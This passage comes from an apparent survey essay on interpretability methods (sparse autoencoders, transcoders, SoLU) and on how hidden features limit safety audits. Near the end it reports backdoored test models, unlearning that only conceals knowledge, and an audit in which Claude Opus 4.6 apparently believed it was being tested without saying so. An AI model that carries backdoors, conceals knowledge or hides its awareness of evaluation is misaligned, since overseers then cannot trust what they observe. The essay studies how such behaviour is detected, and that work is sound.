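Nearly all these measurements average over ordinary text, which seriously limits their ability to detect hidden features. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 100,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, making the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss then rises by 0.00005 nats. An increase of 0.058 nats, roughly equivalent to the 2.9% in Goodfire's experiment, could result from losing more than a thousand such features completely.

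Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. He recommends asking how much less computation would have produced a model with the worse loss, because that makes the damage easier to see.

Rare features may be the ones that matter for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (November 2026) objected that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the text it used. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explanations should also be tested on unusual inputs. The post suggests jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), nonsense text, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt.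 It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

In work from Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues report that a language model, using only the descriptions, wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions hold beyond the text they came from, at least for stronger activations. But this test produces more extreme examples of a role that researchers already know about, so it would not reveal a second role that the description omits. One neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado but also, rarely, to tornadoes, and no amount of text about Colorado would reveal the response to tornadoes.

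The objection applies equally to SoLU, whose performance Elhage and colleagues also judged mainly by average loss and a few standard tests. To compare a SoLU model fairly with an ordinary one, researchers would ablate weak activations in both the same way, using jailbreaks and other unusual inputs, and report the tokens on which the loss rises most instead of the average.

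## Reading an unmodified model with learned dictionaries

Researchers can also leave a finished model unchanged and train a second network to describe its activations. Anthropic's interpretability team turned to this method in 2023, after failing to build language models with only monosemantic neurons. The method can't hide features within the model, because it doesn't change the model. But the second network can miss features, and some versions describe computations that the model never performs.

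### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, and the autoencoder processed each recorded vector x in three steps:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every entry in a long list, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ). Training sets eᵢ and bᵢ, and most activations are zero.
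2. Each entry has its own learned direction, dᵢ. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary and treat each entry as a candidate feature.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. With a learned constant c, the reconstruction is x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete.

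The second term also distorts the description. Suppose x consists of a single feature with strength s, and one dictionary entry of length 1 matches its direction exactly. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets a reading of 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets a reading of zero. A weak feature can therefore drop out of the description even though the dictionary has an entry for it. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k highest scores, but they still omit any feature that scores below the cutoff.

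Training the autoencoder leaves the model's weights fixed, so it can't move a feature from one place in the model to another or alter any prediction. The predictions change only if someone replaces x with x̂ and runs the rest of the model.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, contains whatever the listed parts do not account for, like the residual in Steerling-8B. Here, though, x comes from a model that finished training before the dictionary existed.

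If the error consisted only of features that had not yet got an entry, longer dictionaries should eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found reasons to doubt this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quote their fitted curve for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B in a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. With n entries, the unexplained fraction of the variance is

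0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 entries to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. The share is projected never to fall below 18.6%, however large the dictionary, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone has trained.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part that a linear function of x can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers they studied, the remainder stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries was fixed. They then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. The remainder therefore probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary would pick up than the predictable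 part does. The remainder still matters to the model, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Repeatedly extending a dictionary may therefore give finer descriptions of text it already handled well but help little with the rest.

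### Feature absorption

Anyone with the model and the dictionary can compute the reconstruction error. A dictionary entry can also look like a complete detector for a feature but fail to activate on some of its cases, which is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem feature absorption.

The main example comes from Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary entry seems to detect tokens that start with the letter S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", although a linear probe finds the first-letter information there and the model can name the letter. An entry for "short" in its various forms is active instead. Its direction aligns much less with the "starts with S" direction than the first entry's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

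Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other entry. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction. So the model was using the "starts with S" feature on "short", but the dictionary had included it in the "short" entry.

The penalty in the loss favors this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1.

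| Dictionary | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" (times λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "starts with S" | "starts with S" and "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| With absorption | "starts with S" | "short", whose direction is the sum of both | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so training favours the second. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general one, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

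Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in longer dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main entry misses three of a concept's ten cases because other entries cover them, so the absorption score is 30%. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases that several other entries share and cases where the main entry is only weakly active.

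The specific features can also disappear into the general one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for dictionaries that represent apples, bananas and pears with a single fruit direction. Suppose k such features are active, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, and the penalty is λ per active entry. Separate entries cost kλ, while one shared entry costs λ plus a squared error of kα². The shared entry is cheaper when

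λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active features and α = 0.5, that happens once λ exceeds 0.375. In this case the lost distinctions do show up as reconstruction error.

### Scores that overstate what a dictionary covers

Later work has reduced some of these problems, but enlarging the dictionary still reduces one while worsening another. Shi and colleagues report results from SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark covering more than 200 autoencoders. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of autoencoder, but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains a series of nested dictionaries, and even the smallest must reconstruct the activations by itself, so training favors separate entries for general features.

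A chess model allows a more direct check on missing features, because researchers know the state of the board at every move. In one comparison in the survey, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for having single entries that track properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Researchers who knew which properties to look for could therefore recover nearly all of this information from the activations, even though much of it had no clean entry in the dictionaries.

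The usual measures are poor at detecting such gaps. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, autoencoders explained up to 71% of the variance but matched only 7–9% of the directions, and almost all the ones they matched were common. In another test, researchers froze parts of the dictionary at random values and trained only the rest. The usual automated descriptions fit its entries with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary.

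Even the share of variance explained can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activations put most of the variance along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, so an autoencoder that reproduces it gets a nearly perfect score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. Their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained.

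They also trained autoencoders repeatedly from different random starting points. In five affected models, they took the 50 entries whose removal hurt predictions most. On average, 44 to 48 of these had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries picked at random. When they separated out the dominant direction before training, 73–99.5% of the top 50 had a match, but only 44–68% of the whole dictionary did. Which features a reader sees still depends partly on chance, so someone searching for a missing feature should try several dictionaries.

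### When the description replaces the computation

An autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in a model. To trace how features produce other features, researchers often use a transcoder (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output using a large dictionary of entries, only a few of which are active at once. If a transcoder replaces each MLP layer, researchers can follow a computation from entry to entry. But they are then following the replacement model's computation, and the original may reach the same output in a different way.

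Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input number separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). He trained a transcoder on random inputs plus one repeated input, which began 1, 1, 1 and was otherwise zero. Handling each number in that input separately takes three active entries. The transcoder instead learned a single entry for the whole input, although the original network has no such entry. Penalising differences in how the two networks respond to small changes in the input removed that entry in this example.

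Each entry in a cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers, so a feature that persists through ten layers needs only one entry. According to Shi and colleagues, this let researchers trace 61% of the influence in an 18-layer model without passing through an error term, up from 37%. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that writing to all later layers can also let the transcoder leave out steps of the model's computation.

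The researchers built a network by hand to compute "a differs from b, and c differs from d", where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

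The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer entries was active on any of them. Eight first-layer entries acted as a lookup table. Four of these each detected one input combination for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the network computes the answer in one step, but cutting the link between the real network's layers destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

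The incentive is nearly the same as for absorption. The penalty depends on the length of an entry's combined output to all layers, according to a longer online version of the paper. An entry that writes equally to N layers gets a penalty of √N, whereas using a separate entry for each layer would give a total penalty of N. For two layers, the penalties are again 1.41 and 2.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. When Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the text of the MIT software licence, per-layer transcoders show entries for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these entries made the model predict "selling", even on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these entries in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. But the model's true computation is unknown, and they accept that the cross-layer version could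 be right. They propose penalising the output to each layer separately. A reader who tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active entries were distributed across layers.

Tracing with ordinary autoencoders can also give misleading results. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single entries from TopK autoencoders and found that this changed which entries the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74–89% of cases. Standard methods assume the selection stays the same. When Li updated the selection, the median error in predicting the next layer's entries fell from 0.74 to 0.12 in one pair of autoencoders. But the correction worsened predictions of how the model's output would change on a grammar task, because entries that switched on or off implied a bigger change than actually occurred. Some of what a circuit traced this way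 shows is therefore a property of the dictionary.

### Interference between readable parts

A perfect dictionary would still leave the connections between features hard to read. Turner and colleagues showed this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 entries and calculated the direct connections between all the readable parts, including input tokens, transcoder entries and output tokens.

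In the simplest case, such a connection is the dot product of the direction one part writes to the residual stream and the direction another part reads. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, but the model has 4,096 possible output tokens. By the capacity bound, each token's direction gets at most a sixteenth of a dimension on average, so writing towards one token unavoidably writes towards others.

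The strongest direct connection from the input token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, meaning a connection that either makes no difference or makes predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths usually outweigh it. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so this isn't a fault in the dictionary. Someone who ranked connections by size would still wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

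Ranking connections by their effect on the output works better. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. However, writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million connections, so about 99 million remained. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the 331 million provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections for a tiny model. They suspect that a better choice of units would leave fewer connections to read.

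### Missing from the description or moved in the model

Leaving the architecture alone avoids only one of the two problems that Elhage and colleagues raised about SoLU. A dictionary can't make a feature harder to find in the model, because learning the dictionary doesn't change the model's activations. It can still lead someone to mistake a partial account for a full one. Chanin and colleagues warn that the gap at "short" leads to "a false sense of understanding", almost the same words that Elhage and colleagues used.

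The main advantage is that the original model remains available for checking. Chanin and colleagues could establish what had happened to "starts with S" because they applied the probe, the dictionary and the ablation to the same fixed model. A researcher can also probe a finished SoLU model, and may find a feature that no labelled neuron carries. But the researcher can't tell from the finished model where that feature would have been under ordinary training, and so also needs ordinary models for comparison.

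A large reconstruction error shows which tokens a description handles poorly, even if nobody has a particular feature in mind. But absorption and skipped steps can both occur with perfect reconstruction. To detect them, someone has to suspect a particular feature or step and intervene on the original model.

Dictionaries also take a lot of computation to train. Shi and colleagues report that training one public set of more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. But a researcher who finds a gap in a dictionary can train another on the same activations, whereas correcting a redesigned model means training a new one, which may arrange its features differently.

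## How to weigh a gain in legibility against hidden features

Whether a more legible design is worthwhile depends on the researcher's goal. Every neuron that becomes readable helps a researcher discover how language models carry out particular tasks, even if other features become harder to read. But a researcher who wants to rule out something in a model, such as a concealed goal, has to worry mainly about the part that remains unread, because a careful search would have missed it there.

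### Finding mechanisms and ruling them out

SoLU helped Elhage and colleagues understand individual neurons and draw a rough map of a language model's layers. Early neurons often join tokens into words, so that "Trend" followed by "ing" becomes "Trending". Middle layers deal with more abstract ideas, and late neurons turn words back into tokens. The team also saw neurons split as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Researchers can use a map like this to decide what to look for in other models, even if half of each layer is unreadable.

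Researchers also don't need a single model to be legible throughout to make discoveries. If a redesign makes some features harder to read, they can study those features in an ordinary model instead, as long as they have some reason to think the two models work in similar ways.

A claim that a feature is absent applies to one particular model, usually the one people will use, so examining another model is no substitute for examining that one. The strength of the claim also depends on how much of the model the search covered. Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly", and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

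### Positions on the trade-off

Elhage and colleagues judged SoLU an improvement on balance because they understood many more features than before. They did not think legible neurons would be enough. GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and even if teams of contractors interpreted them all, people would still need a way to combine the results into general statements about the model. Elhage and colleagues wanted SoLU to make a long reverse-engineering project easier by helping researchers find features. That goal is compatible with their warning about a false sense of understanding, which matters most when someone claims that a feature is absent.

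A more pessimistic view is that no redesign of the neurons can solve the problem. If the superposition hypothesis is right, ordinary training produces networks that store more concepts than they have neurons, because doing so lowers the loss. A redesigned network of the same size that predicts text equally well must still store most of those concepts. Any that are no longer mixed into the activity people read must be in a part of the network they don't examine. Adding neurons would not help for long, because there is always a finer distinction that would lower the loss slightly. On this view, a model that looks interpretable may be more dangerous than one that obviously isn't, because people will trust it more.

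This argument assumes that ordinary networks already use their neurons about as efficiently as possible, but some evidence suggests they do not. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of legible neurons. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became more legible through changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. Contrary to the pessimists, he concludes that researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them. If he is right, there may be little reason to redesign networks for legibility.

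The point about ever finer distinctions is harder to answer, and it suggests that every model will have some features we haven't interpreted. But those features would matter much less if they represented only fine shades of meaning than if they included a goal.

Nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that is legible, needs little extra compute and demonstrably hides nothing. SoLU adds little compute, but nobody has shown that it leaves other features as readable as before. Weight-sparse transformers let people trace small computations from start to finish, but they need far more compute than dense models.

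In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, which aims for complete understanding. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments. Hidden features matter less in such work when there is an independent way to check the result. For example, if neurons are used to detect harmful text, testing them on labelled text will show how often they miss it, whatever else they represent. There is no comparable test for the claim that a model has no concealed goals.

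### Uses of partly legible models

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in ordinary open-weight models are useful for safety work. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Neither method required labelled examples or further training.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons' output vectors for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. This worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore most attractive when nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour.

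Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) had introduced, using models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

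Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are the closest parallel to the worry about SoLU. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. A lower score on a test of that knowledge could mean that the model has lost it or only that it no longer shows it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge, and studying neurons helped them see how. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor.

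A change in training can make information look absent from a model that still contains it, and a partly legible model can be enough to reveal this. But comparing the fine-tuned model with its base was easier than comparing a SoLU model with an ordinary one would be. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron has an obvious counterpart, while the neurons of a SoLU model trained from scratch have no obvious counterparts in an ordinary model.

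Researchers have also audited models without using neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. They rewarded both copies for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated this with independent methods. AI agents were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the descriptions.

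Nearly all these successes consist of finding something. A backdoor is an important finding even if most of the model remains uninterpreted, but an auditor who finds nothing can't conclude much without knowing how often the method misses. Detecting harmful text is a partial exception, since people who rely on a detector also trust it when it flags nothing.

None of these models had been redesigned for legibility, so the results show that partial legibility is useful but don't show that a redesign is. They also mean that a redesign now has to improve on what researchers can already do with ordinary models.

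### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how a redesign could make a model more or less legible overall. Suppose that a share s of a layer's features are spread over many neurons and the rest are neuron-aligned. In the ordinary model, people can read 35% of the aligned features and 40% of the spread ones. The redesign raises the figure for aligned features to 60% but lowers the figure for spread features to 10%. (The 35% and 60% are borrowed from the SoLU ratings, which counted neurons and not features. The other two figures have no source.) The share of all features that people can read is then

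before: 0.35(1 − s) + 0.40s

after: 0.60(1 − s) + 0.10s

and the difference is 0.25 − 0.55s. The redesign pays overall only if s is below 0.25/0.55, or about 45%. If 30% of the features are spread, the readable share rises from 36.5% to 45%. If 70% are spread, it falls from 38.5% to 25%.

Nobody knows s for a real language model, and different theories imply different values. If MLP layers hold many more features than neurons, most features must share neurons and s could be well above 45%. If Linsefors is right that MLP neurons contain little superposition, s could be much lower.

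The calculation also assumes that the redesign leaves s unchanged, although SoLU is meant to turn spread features into aligned ones. If the redesign lowers s from 60% to 40%, the readable share rises from 38% to 40%, whereas it would fall to 30% if s stayed at 60%. To judge a redesign, researchers therefore need to know how many features changed form as well as how readable each group is afterwards.

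A plain count can mislead even if all these figures are right, because it gives a feature for semicolons the same weight as a feature for deception. If 30% of the features are spread and each matters w times as much as an aligned one, the redesign gains 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 on the aligned features and loses 0.30 × 0.3 × w = 0.09w on the spread ones, so it is a net gain only if w is below about 1.9. With w = 3, the readable share weighted by importance falls from 38% to 32%, although the unweighted share rises from 36.5% to 45%.

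The value of w depends on the purpose. If importance means effect on the average loss, w is probably below 1. Elhage and colleagues expected that especially important features might get their own neurons, and Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely people can describe it. Counting every feature equally would then make the redesign look worse than it is. For a safety audit, however, a concealed behaviour can matter even if it appears once in a million conversations and has almost no effect on the average loss. If such behaviours tend to be in the spread features, w could be very large.

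The same numbers show how a false sense of understanding can distort an audit. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous feature. If the feature exists, the search finds it with probability r, and there are no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the feature exists is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr), with p = 0.1.

| Model and type of feature | Chance of finding it (r) | Probability that it exists after an empty search |
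|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, aligned | 35% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, spread | 40% | 6.3% |
| Redesigned, aligned | 60% | 4.3% |
| Redesigned, spread | 10% | 9.1% |

If the feature is spread, a search of the redesigned model that finds nothing is almost no evidence of its absence, because it lowers the probability that the model has the feature only from 10% to 9.1%. An auditor who knew only that 60% of aligned features are readable, and assumed the same of all features, would report 4.3%. The redesign would have made the auditor more confident even though it made the search less reliable.

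### Checks on a redesigned model

To tell whether a redesigned model has hidden features or lost them, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary model that was trained on the same data and performs equally well. If the redesigned model performs worse than the ordinary one, a missing feature may have been dropped instead of hidden. Researchers should therefore compare a weaker design with a smaller ordinary model that has the same loss. For SoLU without the extra LayerNorm, the ordinary model would be 30–50% smaller.

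Researchers can then replace each neuron's activity in both models with what its label predicts, and measure how much performance remains. In a SoLU model, the replacement has to happen after the LayerNorm. Switching off only the unlabelled neurons would not be enough, because a hidden feature in a SoLU model may consist of weak activity in many neurons, including some with good labels, and part of the feature would remain in those. If the replacement lowers performance more in the redesigned model than in the ordinary one, the redesigned model relies more on activity that the labels do not explain.

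The damage is easy to understate. Researchers often measure it against the damage from setting a whole layer to zero. In a reply to Bushnaq, leogao says this gives misleadingly large numbers for the performance recovered. Suppose zeroing the layer raises the loss by 5 nats and keeping only the readable part raises it by 0.25. The readable part then recovers 95% of the performance, but at the rate seen in the SoLU experiments, an increase of 0.25 nats is like shrinking the model to 28% of its size.

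The average loss can also stay the same when a model's predictions change. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50% and two wrong tokens 40% and 10%. If removing the unread part swaps the two wrong tokens' probabilities, the loss on that token doesn't change. KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after the removal, rises from zero to 0.42 nats. *DUNE* (2026) uses this measure to check a method that splits polysemantic units in an existing model into subunits that add up to the original. It reports how readable the subunits are separately from how well they preserve the model's predictions, and tests of redesigned models should do the same.

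Raters should see both weak and strong activations from both models, without knowing which model they come from. If a neuron activates at a strength of 5 on 100 tokens and 0.1 on 10,000 others, the strong activations add up to 500 and the weak ones to 1,000, but a rater who sees only the top 20 passages would see none of the weak ones. For SoLU, raters also need passages chosen by activation after the LayerNorm. Unrelated text at weak activations suggests hidden features only if the ordinary model has less of it and removing those activations makes the predictions worse.

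The most direct test of whether a redesign hides features is to search for the spread features in both models with the same tool, because the choice of tool can make a large difference. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder on their sparse transformer, in which they knew the exact vector that each neuron adds. The similarity between each true vector and its closest match was 52.6% higher on average for the transcoder, and its final reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. Researchers who used a transcoder on one model and a sparse autoencoder on the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the architecture.

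A transcoder would also suit SoLU. The LayerNorm lies between the layer's input and output, so features that are faint before it and strong after it would appear at the strength that later layers receive. Natural language autoencoders would suit this comparison less well. Each one starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two models being compared would have different interpreters. Their training also rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

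To claim that something is absent, researchers need to estimate r, the chance that a search would find it if it were there. They could plant known behaviours in both models and ask auditors who don't know about them to search. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with missing up to 14% of such behaviours. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training, so a behaviour planted by fine-tuning may use neurons that people can already read. Planting some behaviours during the original training would make the test more realistic.

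Finally, researchers should convert any rise in a model's loss into the equivalent reduction in training computation. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because low losses take far more computation to reach. In 2024 he estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Neel Nanda replied that such conversions are difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find.

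For SoLU, a difference in model size can be roughly converted into a difference in training computation. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to a model's size, the computation needed for training grows with the square of the size, so a 5% difference in size is about a 10% difference in computation. Without the extra LayerNorm, a SoLU model performs like one that would have taken only 25–49% as much computation to train. A loss in performance from a redesign affects everyone who trains or uses the model, whereas the loss from inserting an autoencoder affects only the researcher's copy and measures how much the autoencoder's description leaves out.
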